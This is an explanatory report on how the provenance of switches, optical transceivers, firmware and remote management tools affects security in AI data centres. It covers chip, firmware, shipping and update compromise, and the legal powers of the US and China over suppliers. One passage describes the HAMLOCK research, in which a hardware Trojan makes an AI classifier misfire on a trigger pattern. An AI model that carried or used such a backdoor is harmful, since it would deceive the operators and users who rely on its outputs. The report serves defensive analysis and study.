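# Foreign-made switches, firmware and remote diagnostic tools in AI data centres: provenance as a security risk

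## Components, firmware and what provenance means

The provenance of a piece of equipment is the record of who designed, made, assembled, programmed, shipped, updated and serviced it and its code, and where. An AI data centre is a facility full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. Its switches, cables, servers, power supplies and cooling controllers come from suppliers in many countries, and most of these parts run code that the supplier can change after delivery. The worry is that a supplier, or a government with power over one, could use a component to get into the facility, take data out of it or stop it working. American and Chinese officials voice this worry mainly about equipment from each other's countries.

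Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count supply-chain compromise among the main threats to AI data centres. They write that hostile actors, including states, target servers, AI chips and networking gear to install backdoors. A backdoor is a means of access that someone deliberately builds into a product and hides from its owner. They argue that the rush for AI hardware has created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". They cite software incidents, such as the malicious package that attackers added to the dependencies of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, in December 2022. They cite no hardware incidents, so that part of the warning rests on plausibility.

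### From a prompt to a chip and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot, it travels over the internet to what Guo and Tomlinson call the access zone, the part of the data centre that faces outside networks. A server there, the AI gateway, filters the request, often logs it, and picks a machine to answer it. The request reaches that machine through one or more switches, devices that forward data between the machines on a network. Where the link is fibre, the request also passes through an optical transceiver at each end, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back.

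The machine that answers a user's question is a server with general-purpose processors, network cards and several AI chips. One GB300 NVL72 rack from the American company NVIDIA holds 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors, according to Lenovo Press. Memory packaged with each AI chip holds some or all of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The chips use the weights to process the question and produce the answer piece by piece.

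NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, a reference design for clusters of these racks, puts the largest model that fits in one tray at 1,920 billion weights, stored at four bits each. Larger models have to run across several trays, and the chips in those trays pass intermediate results to one another as they work. Within a rack, they use NVIDIA's own short-range links and switches. Between racks, they use the back-end fabric, a high-speed network that joins the AI chips and is separate from the network that serves users. Each chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to this fabric, split over two independent sets of switches, so losing one set slows the chip down but doesn't cut it off.

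If the answer draws on a company's documents, the server fetches them from storage. NVIDIA's design runs that traffic over the same network as users' requests, while Juniper's *AI Use Case and Reference Design* gives storage a separate fabric. The finished answer then leaves through the gateway. Training uses much the same equipment with a different load. Raw data enters storage through a transfer server, and the chips then exchange updates to the weights over the back-end fabric for weeks. Every so often they write a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, back to storage.

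### Management, power and cooling

Operators configure, monitor and restart all this equipment over a separate management network. In NVIDIA's design, this network connects the management ports on the switches and the more capable network cards to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small computer on a server board that lets operators control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can change start-up settings and install new firmware. The management network carries little data compared with the back-end fabric, but it reaches almost all the equipment. For that reason, Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats management as a point from which one compromise can spread across a whole cluster.

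Power and cooling have their own controllers. Lenovo Press describes how, in the GB300 rack, a coolant distribution unit feeds liquid through a manifold to cold plates on the chips, while air cools the transceivers and drives. Building-management software oversees the plant outside the rack. Guo and Tomlinson leave these systems to a separate NIST effort, but note that an attack on them can also take a data centre out of service. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) recounts how, in October 2026, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, forcing the stores to throw away stock. AI chips under load also depend on cooling, so an attacker could stop them without access to any data by making a controller report a false temperature or close a valve.

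### Firmware

Firmware is software stored in a device that starts the device and runs its hardware, below the operating system. The manufacturer installs the first version at the factory. Most devices now keep firmware in rewritable memory, so someone can replace it later.

Nearly every device in a server has its own firmware because it contains a small processor or programmable chip that does a job the server's main processor cannot do for it. A power supply has to regulate voltage before the main processor has any power. A drive has to decide where on its memory chips each block of data goes. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.12.1* has twenty entries for a single AI server, each with its own version number. Besides NVIDIA's own parts, they include a network card from Intel, an internal switch chip from Broadcom, drives from Micron and SK Hynix, and power supplies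 from Delta and LiteON. Those companies have their headquarters in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but their factories may be in other countries.

For a full rack, the newest version in NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* covers ten components in a compute tray, nine in a switch tray and four in the power shelves. Over the six releases on that page, the AI chips' firmware changed every time and the power supplies' firmware never did. For one of its switch trays, NVIDIA lists a size of 225 kilobytes for the firmware of a root of trust (a protected part that the other checks assume is correct) and 2.3 gigabytes for the operating system.

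Even a cable module can belong on the list. OIF's *CMIS* (2025), a white paper from an industry body for optical networking, describes the common specification that switches and network cards use to manage the modules plugged into them. The switch or card, called the host, is connected to the module by a pair of wires, over which it reads and writes 256 bytes of the module's memory at a time. In more advanced modules, it can switch between pages of memory to reach thousands of settings and readings. The host can read the temperature, voltage, vendor name and serial number, and it can send standard commands to upgrade the module. The specification also covers plain copper cables, though the simplest modules have only the 256 bytes. OIF (2024) calls upgrades the most common use of the command channel into a module. The vendor name and serial number come from the module's own memory, so an operator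 who builds an inventory from them relies on whatever someone wrote there.

Firmware matters for security because it runs underneath the tools that would normally detect an intruder. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it has high privileges and stays in place when an operator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk. They rank threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that an AI data centre faces.

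### Provenance as a set of questions

A label such as "Made in Taiwan" shows only one fact about a device, usually where final assembly took place. On 30 October 2026, the American law firm WilmerHale published a longer list of things for companies that build data centres to check. It advises them to find out who designs, manufactures, assembles, programs, updates and services the hardware, firmware and software in their power, cooling, control, security and network systems, and in which countries this work is done. It also advises them to identify who ultimately owns or controls each vendor.

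Who designed and made a device, and where, is settled by the time it is delivered, but who updates and services it can change for as long as it runs. A vendor can move its firmware team to another country or be sold to a new owner without any change to the devices already installed. The same applies to remote diagnostic tools, which send equipment data to a vendor or let the vendor log in to find and repair faults. Their provenance depends on who currently receives the data or can log in. Buyers therefore have to keep their provenance records up to date, since a certificate of origin from the day of purchase covers only part of this.

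Ownership can be hard to determine, even for governments. When Fierce Network published *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, it was unclear whether the planned US ban on these modules would cover only the two leading Chinese makers or every supplier with a relationship to China, including subsidiaries.

### One switch, several nationalities

The AIS1600-64O is a switch for large AI clusters. Its vendor, Edgecore Networks, announced it from Hsinchu, Taiwan. The chip that forwards its traffic is the Tomahawk 6 from Broadcom, an American company. Knowing both companies is not enough to determine which factory fabricated the chip or where workers assembled the board.

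The switch has 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second each, and the reseller EPS Global's product page, *AIS1600-64O*, advertises a pre-loaded installer for open network operating systems. Edgecore Networks pairs the switch with SONiC, an open-source system whose code cannot be attributed to any one country. In *How SONiC Powers the World's Largest AI Infrastructure*, Lu and Mahajan (2026), who work at Microsoft and Broadcom, describe a community of chip makers, equipment makers and cloud operators behind the code. The Linux Foundation's *SONiC, the Leading Open Source Network Operating System, Sees Unparalleled Growth* (2024) counted 4,250 contributors from more than 520 organisations. Both Broadcom and the Chinese company Alibaba pledged support when the project moved to that foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Software for Open Networking in the Cloud (SONiC)*.

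The ports still need transceivers. Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms supply roughly two-thirds of the world's units, so suppose the buyer chooses Chinese ones. Each transceiver is itself assembled from parts. Cisco (2026), which sells its own transceivers, lists signal-processing chips, lasers and silicon photonics as separate branches of its supply chain.

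Whether the switch counts as foreign-made depends on who is asking. A customs officer might call it Taiwanese. An operator in Virginia who worries about Beijing will look at the modules. On this evidence, an operator in Shanghai who worries about Washington has equally good reason to look at the Broadcom chip. Who compiled the switch's copy of SONiC and who can send it an update may matter more to an attacker than where any of the parts were made.

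### Backdoors, vulnerabilities and dependence

Public argument about foreign equipment tends to run together three risks that call for different evidence and different remedies.

A backdoor is access that someone deliberately installed and hid, and outsiders can rarely prove either act. Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* quotes a typical case, a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said that US energy officials had found unexplained communication equipment in some Chinese-made power inverters. One of them said that some batteries also contained undocumented cellular radios. Reuters could not determine how many devices the officials had examined. The report remains an allegation, and even if it is accurate, the devices could have had a channel their owners did not know about without anyone having put it there for spying or sabotage.

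A vulnerability is a flaw that gives an attacker access or control, whether or not anyone intended it. Every vendor in every country has vulnerabilities in its products. Guo and Tomlinson list several kinds that researchers have found in BMCs, including leaked credentials and insecure remote interfaces. An unfixed flaw is as useful to an intruder as a backdoor, but an honest vendor will repair it through a firmware update. An operator who refuses all updates from a distrusted supplier is therefore left with that supplier's known flaws.

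Depending on a supplier carries risk even without an attack. A supplier may stop supplying because its own government or the buyer's forbids the sale, or because it goes out of business. Li (2026) warned in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that losing new Chinese modules before Western capacity catches up could delay clusters and leave expensive AI chips idle. Chinese buyers of American chips have already had supplies restricted, since US export controls exist to keep advanced chips from countries that Washington regards as adversaries. Buyers also depend on the quality of a supplier's updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows machines, according to TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*.

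The dispute over Chinese-made optical transceivers shows what happens when the risk of attack is mixed up with the risk of depending on a foreign supplier. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, found consultants divided over how seriously to take the modules as a cybersecurity risk. Fierce Network judged that stealing data through them is not very easy, and two vendors it spoke to guessed that Washington's real aim was to remove a chokepoint. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that Chinese components are both a route for attack and a chokepoint. Both may be true, but a second supplier or a stockpile would relieve the chokepoint without removing a backdoor, and a sudden ban aimed at backdoors can cause the shortage that the dependence argument warns of.

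### What an attacker would want

Model weights are the obvious target for theft. IAPS puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief can use a stolen copy immediately. Their size offers some protection against exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a facility. A model at NVIDIA's one-tray limit of 1,920 billion four-bit weights takes up 960 gigabytes, which is hard to move unnoticed. Checkpoints deserve the same care as the finished weights because each is a "portable copy of the model", as the Foundation for American Innovation puts it. The foundation also considers training data and proprietary algorithms valuable, and a description of an algorithm can be small enough to send in an email.

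Customers' prompts, which may contain a company's source code or a patient's history, are another target. They are more exposed than the weights because they cross the user-facing network and often stay in the gateway's logs. Credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, have little value in themselves, but an intruder with an administrator's credentials for the management network does not need a flaw or a backdoor in each machine.

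Some attackers would aim to disrupt an AI system without stealing anything. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that intruders may aim to slow a system down, flood it with false alarms or make a model less accurate. Large training runs are an attractive target. Guo and Tomlinson note that a single failed machine can set off a cascade that halts weeks of work, and that hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, in facilities large enough for such runs. Sabotage that looked like an ordinary hardware failure could go unrecognised for a long time.

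## How a supplier or a state could compromise a product

An attacker who wants to steal model weights, prompts or credentials, or to stall a training run, can break into a working data centre from outside or alter a component it uses. They can alter the component at seven points in its life: chip design, fabrication, board assembly, firmware build, shipping, updates and repair. The point they choose largely determines how many customers receive the altered product and how likely one of them is to notice.

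### Chip design and fabrication

A chip begins as code that describes what its circuits should do, and design software turns that code into a layout of transistors. The designer's engineers could add a circuit that stays inactive until a particular signal arrives, and so could outside companies that supply ready-made blocks of circuitry or the design software. Every chip made from the design would contain the added circuit, so the attacker would reach all of the product's customers. Engineers who review and simulate the code might spot the addition, but customers have little chance of finding it unless the chip misbehaves.

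The layout then goes to a foundry, a chip factory that is often in a different country from the designer. Foundry staff handle the layout files and the masks (the stencils used to print the layout onto silicon), so they could alter a few transistors. The change would affect every chip printed from those masks. The designer could compare a finished chip with the original layout, but a thorough comparison means stripping the chip layer by layer, which destroys it.

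Researchers call a malicious circuit of this kind a hardware Trojan and have built working ones. *A2* (2016) describes a processor that Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan fabricated with a tiny extra circuit that gathers charge each time a program repeats an unusual operation. When the charge is high enough, the circuit gives that program full control of the processor.

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to custom chips that run AI models. They altered up to three neurons in an image classifier so that a small pattern in a picture, such as a red square, drove the neurons' output unusually high. One circuit added to the chip detects that output, and another then pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. The altered model still classifies pictures containing the pattern correctly on clean hardware, so the attack can't be detected by checking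 the model alone. The attack worked every time on three standard sets of test images, and the extra circuitry used as little as 0.01% of the chip's area and power.

These are laboratory demonstrations. Amgain and colleagues targeted small devices such as cameras and excluded GPUs, the type of AI chip that NVIDIA sells to data centres. They argued that hardware tests would miss their Trojan but did not run such tests. In their attack, the victim also gives its model to the chip's manufacturer, which lets the attacker edit it. A data centre that loads its own weights onto general-purpose AI chips does not give the manufacturer that opportunity. Amgain and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has observed widespread incidents of this kind in AI chips.

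At least one commercial chip has been the subject of a disputed backdoor claim. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into a programmable chip with military uses. Some early commentary blamed China, although the American company Actel had designed the chip. Microsemi, which owned Actel, denied building in a backdoor and said the function was an internal test facility.

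### Board assembly and firmware build

Contract manufacturers solder chips onto circuit boards and usually load the first firmware. Their staff, and the distributors who supply the parts, could swap a chip for a lookalike, add one or load altered firmware. The change could affect a whole production batch or only one customer's boards, since a factory that builds servers to a cloud company's specification knows who will receive them. An added part is easier to find than an altered transistor because an inspector can compare the board with its drawings. In 2018, Bloomberg alleged this sort of tampering in Supermicro servers, but the companies involved denied it.

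Firmware is easier to alter than hardware. Developers write the code, a build server turns it into the file that devices run, and the vendor signs that file with a cryptographic key so that devices can check where it came from. Developers, suppliers of third-party code and anyone who breaks into the build server can all make changes before the vendor signs the file. The altered file then carries the vendor's genuine signature, and every customer who installs that version gets the change.

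Outsiders have compromised American vendors' products. Russia's foreign intelligence service put malicious code into builds of Orion, SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it in 2020. The malicious updates went out from March, but nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye was investigating a breach of its own systems. The White House later said that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls' operating system, including in some versions from 2012. The code could let an intruder log in as an administrator or decrypt private traffic. Neither case gives any reason to think the vendor cooperated, and a buyer who checked only the vendor's nationality would have found nothing wrong.

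### Shipping, and the interception of Cisco equipment

Carriers, customs officers, warehouse staff and resellers all handle a product between the factory and the customer. A state that controls part of this route can open the box, change the firmware or add a device, and send it on. This method compromises only the intercepted units, and it is unlikely to be discovered because nobody except the customer who receives them has an altered unit to examine.

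The US National Security Agency (NSA) has tampered with equipment in transit. Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*, published in May 2014, draws on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, including a June 2010 account that an NSA manager wrote for colleagues. According to the manager, the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets and took them to a secret location. Staff installed "beacon implants", which later contact the NSA over the internet and give it access, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. The manager described such operations as among the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit.

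A fuller copy, which Der Spiegel published in January 2015, identifies the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment as a target. The NSA had intercepted equipment bound for its internet backbone. After several months an implant contacted the NSA, and analysts discovered that it also gave them a route into the country's mobile network.

Cisco denied working with any government to weaken its products, and nothing in the document indicates that it took part. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained in a letter to President Obama. The company later said that it would ship equipment for especially sensitive customers to addresses with no visible link to them, which makes the right box harder to identify.

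This is much better evidence than a rumour from unnamed officials, since it is the agency's own description of a routine practice. No comparable document about Chinese interception of data-centre equipment has become public. The example also weakens the case for judging equipment by its maker's nationality. The NSA could have done the same to a Huawei router that passed through somewhere the agency could reach, because its access did not depend on Cisco being American.

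### Updates and repair

After delivery, the vendor's update team can keep changing a device's firmware, as can anyone who steals the vendor's signing key or takes over its update server. A data centre that carefully inspected the original version may receive a different one a month later. The server can send an altered update to every customer or to only one.

In 2018, attackers sent malicious software with genuine ASUS signatures through the update service of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker. The security company Kaspersky estimated that more than a million computers might have received it. The code contained a list of about 600 network-card addresses and took no further action on computers whose addresses were not on the list. The operation lasted about five months and had ended by the time Kaspersky found it in January 2019.

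Repair gives access to fewer machines but much more freedom with each. A field engineer may open the case, replace a board, install firmware and log in with high privileges, while a repair depot can do all of this out of the customer's sight. Customers expect a repair to change parts and version numbers, so they have little reason to be suspicious of such changes. Large AI data centres are particularly exposed because some of their hardware fails every day.

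### One shipment or every unit

A change to every unit of a product gives the attacker access to customers it could not have identified in advance, but any customer might expose the change. Suppose, for illustration, that each of *n* customers independently has a probability *p* of noticing it. The probability that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of discovery is 0.1% when the change reaches one customer and 63% when it reaches 1,000. In practice, customers often use the same tools and so miss the same things, but one skilled researcher can expose the change for everyone.

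Changing every unit also puts the attacker's own side at risk, because rivals may find and use the same access. Altering a single shipment avoids most of this risk, but the attacker has to learn where each box is going and repeat the work for each target. Code that stays dormant on most machines, as in the ASUS case, reduces the risk but does not remove it, because every customer still has a copy that someone could examine.

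An ordinary-looking bug may serve an attacker better than any of these. Every customer receives it, only the attacker knows about it, and if someone finds it, the vendor can call it a mistake.

### Can a state compel its suppliers?

The argument that a supplier's country matters assumes that a state can compel its companies to help it, that the companies can comply without anyone finding out, and that the state gains more from the access than it would lose if caught. American and Chinese officials use all three premises against each other.

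To argue that China could compel a supplier to help its intelligence agencies, American officials usually cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017. The article requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to keep what they learn secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request such help, though neither article mentions backdoors or equipment.

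Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, has always denied that the law could force it to sabotage its products. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told foreign reporters in January 2019 that the company had never received such a request and would refuse one. In 2018 Huawei had given the US Federal Communications Commission an opinion from two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. They argued that no Chinese statute authorises an agency to order a manufacturer to install a backdoor. They stressed the words "in accordance with law" and cited Article 8, which protects the lawful rights of individuals and organisations.

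Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that this reading missed the point, because no independent court would protect a company that refused. The statute's limits could therefore do little to restrain the security services. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School also thinks foreigners read too much into Article 7. In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024), he argued that Beijing's leverage over companies does not depend on it. The narrow reading may therefore be right about the text and still offer a foreign buyer little comfort. The state's power over its companies supports the premise better than Article 7 does.

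Since 1 September 2021, China's rules on vulnerabilities have required companies that provide hardware or software in mainland China to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also bar researchers from passing details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021, according to Chinese media, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An engineer at the business had found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the foundation that maintains it without promptly telling the ministry.

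The government can therefore learn of a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and during that time the flaw works on every unpatched unit in the world. Nobody has to alter a product or ask the vendor to lie. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how reports to the ministry reach organisations that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, but it does not prove that spies have used any particular report. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires quick reporting, but the requirement covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

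American law also lets the government compel companies to help it. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, the government could order communications companies to help it collect foreigners' messages and to keep that help secret. Yahoo fought orders under an earlier version of this power and lost in a closed court in 2008, after the government threatened fines of $250,000 a day. These orders concerned access to messages, which is different from making a company alter its product.

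In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help it open a locked iPhone. Apple refused publicly and contested the order until the FBI found another way in. No Chinese company is known to have made a comparable public refusal. This is a real difference between the two systems, but it may not greatly reassure a buyer in Shanghai, who cannot see the cases that stay secret.

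The strongest evidence that a supplier can keep a compromise secret comes from Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. In 2020 the Washington Post reported, from internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read the messages of many of the governments that bought them. The CIA stayed involved until 2018. Most employees did not know, and some engineers who noticed weaknesses received false explanations. Parts of the secret leaked and rumours circulated for years, but governments kept buying the machines. A compromise in modern firmware is harder to hide in one respect, because outsiders can copy the firmware and study it at leisure. But a company still needs only a few insiders to slip a change into a signed build, whereas a change to a chip's design would have to get past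 many more people.

The premise about costs is the hardest to defend as a general rule. Exposure could ruin a company's exports, and Huawei lost foreign contracts over suspicion alone. A state may also have less risky ways to get access. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have already entered critical American networks and stayed undetected for months or years. If hackers can get in through ordinary flaws, a government has less reason to risk one of its leading exporters. But the company bears most of the commercial loss while the state gets the access, and in a war a government might care very little about export sales. The premise is therefore more plausible for a change aimed at one valuable target, or for dormant sabotage, than for routine spying through every unit sold.

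### China's complaint about the H20

In 2025 Chinese regulators applied the same reasoning to an American product, NVIDIA's H20. NVIDIA designed this AI chip for China, reducing its performance to comply with US export limits. In May, Congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to make US regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also proposed exploring location checks on advanced chips.

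China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control devices remotely, according to official statements translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025) and submit supporting documents. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the meeting as a measure to protect Chinese users' data. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs explains, but a formal security review could follow and cut off sales to important buyers.

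The regulator gave little public evidence, and no proof, that the H20 contained tracking or remote-shutdown functions. It cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that unnamed American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it named no test, circuit or affected unit. The proposal to make manufacturers add a tracking function suggests that the lawmakers did not think existing chips already had an adequate one. The regulator did have grounds to ask whether future chips would contain such functions.

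NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argued against building such controls at all. Its main example was the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The company argued that hackers could take over a kill switch, and that a permanent hardware control differs from optional software that the customer knows about and agrees to. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in this position, as Huawei does in its own denials, and neither company's denial settles the matter.

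Without waiting for proof, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. They did so within two weeks of the summons, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A year later, ByteDance and Tencent received China's first deliveries of the more powerful H200, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By then, Chinese-made chips had taken much of the market. Security was probably not Beijing's only motive, since the warnings and import controls also helped domestic chip makers.

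NVIDIA has developed software that customers can install to show which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The software uses network delay to estimate location. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that customers could choose whether to use the software, and PC Guide quoted NVIDIA again assuring customers that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

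NVIDIA announced stricter export-compliance programmes on 30 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. It already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. The software is not a backdoor, because NVIDIA announced the requirement and publishes the code. But an operator who must accept tracking to buy chips has not given the free consent that NVIDIA emphasised in 2025.

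Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require some way to verify where advanced chips are, such as inspections, company declarations or a signal from the chip itself. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering in November 2026 for the annual defence bill. Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do what the bill would require. The industry association NVIDIA belongs to had called the same measures "potentially infeasible".

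Foster's account gives some support to the Chinese regulator's claim that tracking technology was mature, but it does not show that the H20 contained any. No public test has confirmed a hidden tracker or a remote shutdown function in that chip.

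## Network switches and optical transceivers

China's regulator asked about hidden functions in an AI chip, and American officials have similar questions about the equipment that connects AI chips, especially Chinese-made optical transceivers. Most of the data an attacker might want in an AI data centre passes through both switches and transceivers. A switch is a computer that reads the address on every packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) and can send a copy elsewhere, while an ordinary transceiver passes the data on without reading it.

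### Inside a switch

A switch's forwarding chip reads each packet's destination address, looks it up in a table and sends the packet out through the matching port. In the Edgecore switch, a single Tomahawk 6 chip does this for up to 102.4 terabits of traffic per second. Whoever controls the chip's tables can drop packets, reroute them or mirror them, which means sending a copy out through another port. Mirroring is a standard feature that engineers use to find faults. The chip holds each packet only briefly, so an attacker can't use it to store traffic, and each mirrored copy takes up capacity on the port it leaves by.

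A separate control processor, much like the one in a small server, fills in those tables. It receives very little of the traffic because its link to the forwarding chip is far too slow to carry more. A 10-gigabit-per-second link, for example, can carry at most about one ten-thousandth of what the Edgecore switch forwards. An intruder on the processor therefore has to choose what to copy, such as administrators' logins or the traffic of one server.

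The network operating system, such as SONiC, runs on the switch's control processor and holds the configuration, administrator accounts and logs. An attacker who controls it can use every feature of the switch, hide changes from the administrators and record the passwords they type.

A switch's boot loader loads the operating system from storage and starts it. On a switch with secure boot, the start-up code checks the operating system's signature first. The boot loader finishes running before the switch carries traffic, but an attacker who controls it can skip the check and start an altered operating system at every boot, so reinstalling the operating system does not remove the attacker.

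The management port links the control processor to the management network. An outsider who reaches this port needs a password, a key or a flaw to exploit to get in, and can then do whatever an administrator can. Someone who already controls the switch can use the port to attack the BMCs and other switches on the same network.

None of these positions lets an attacker read properly encrypted traffic without the keys. Modern encryption also lets the receiver detect and reject packets that were changed on the way. The attacker can still see the addresses, sizes and timing of packets, and can delay or drop them.

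### Which traffic is encrypted

How much encryption helps depends on where it starts and ends. TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, runs between two programs, so switches and transceivers along the way carry only encrypted contents. MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet, usually covers a single link. The switch at one end encrypts each packet, and the switch at the other end decrypts it to forward it. Used this way, MACsec hides the contents from a transceiver on the link but not from a compromised switch.

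Practice varies between operators, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Traffic | Usual encryption | What an attacker on the path could read |
|---|---|---|
| Between users and the gateway | TLS | Addresses, sizes and timing |
| Between the gateway and the AI servers | Varies; large cloud companies often encrypt it | Whole prompts and answers if unencrypted |
| Back-end fabric | Usually none | Intermediate results, updates to the weights, sometimes the weights |
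| To and from storage | Common on the drives, less consistent on the network | Training data and checkpoints if unencrypted |
| Management network | Standard in modern tools, missing from some older protocols | Passwords and settings sent by older protocols |
| Between data centres | Usually MACsec or similar | Sizes and timing |

The back-end fabric is the largest gap in encryption. AI clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory without involving its main processor. The common forms of RDMA have no built-in encryption, and operators have been reluctant to add anything that might slow the fabric down. Newer network cards can encrypt at high speed, and the Ultra Ethernet standard, published by an industry consortium in June 2025, includes encryption as an option.

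A compromised switch can also use RDMA to reach beyond the traffic passing through it. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2021 that common RDMA equipment had weak protection against forged packets. Someone who can insert packets into the fabric may therefore be able to read or change the memory a server has opened for RDMA.

The model's weights sometimes cross this fabric. In one common training method, each chip stores only a share of the weights and receives the rest from other chips, layer by layer, as it needs them. A single link may carry a small or large part of the model, depending on how the software divides the work.

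*FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026), by the optical-networking market-research company Cignal AI, counters that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, specify MACsec "in many cases". That is some reassurance about their networks, but the number of exceptions is unknown, and Cignal AI does not say how many back-end fabrics use MACsec.

### Inside a transceiver

An outgoing signal enters the transceiver as electrical pulses from the switch. A signal processor cleans up the pulses, and a driver circuit uses them to vary the light from a laser. At the far end, a detector turns the light back into pulses, and a second signal processor corrects for distortion in the fibre. A microcontroller, a very small computer, supervises these components. It sets the laser's power, monitors the temperature and communicates with the switch over the management interface.

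A supplier who tampers with a transceiver's laser can make it weaken or fail early, but the laser cannot interpret the data it carries. The signal processor is better placed to do so because every bit passes through it. It processes signal levels and errors, which does not require sorting the bits into packets. The chip's designer could add circuits to sort them, but the module's assembler could not easily add such circuits to a finished chip.

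A transceiver's microcontroller is normally outside the data path, but someone who controls it can switch off the laser, report false readings or change the signal processor's settings. The two-wire management interface carries about a megabit per second at most, roughly a millionth of the traffic on an 800-gigabit link. The switch starts each exchange on those wires, so the module mostly responds to requests.

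Operators can replace the microcontroller's firmware. In a 2025 demonstration, OIF (2025) listed the firmware in several modules from the host switch's command line. Most of the modules held two versions, one active and one in reserve. The operator loaded a new firmware file into one module and then activated it. OIF has also been working on a common procedure for such updates. A standard module can't download an update by itself, so its maker depends on the operator to install one. The operator can therefore test or refuse a new version, which is harder with equipment that contacts its vendor directly.

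Modules from Chinese companies can also contain important foreign parts. Counterpoint Research describes a supply chain that combines Western chip technology with Chinese precision manufacturing. Cignal AI gives the example of a module sold under a Chinese company's overseas brand, with a signal processor from Marvell and optics from Lumentum, both American companies. Cignal AI says most high-end lasers are made outside China, although one equipment vendor told Fierce Network that most lasers come through China. In a module like the one Cignal AI describes, the Chinese manufacturer would control the assembly and usually the microcontroller's firmware, while an American company would have designed the signal processor, which handles all the data.

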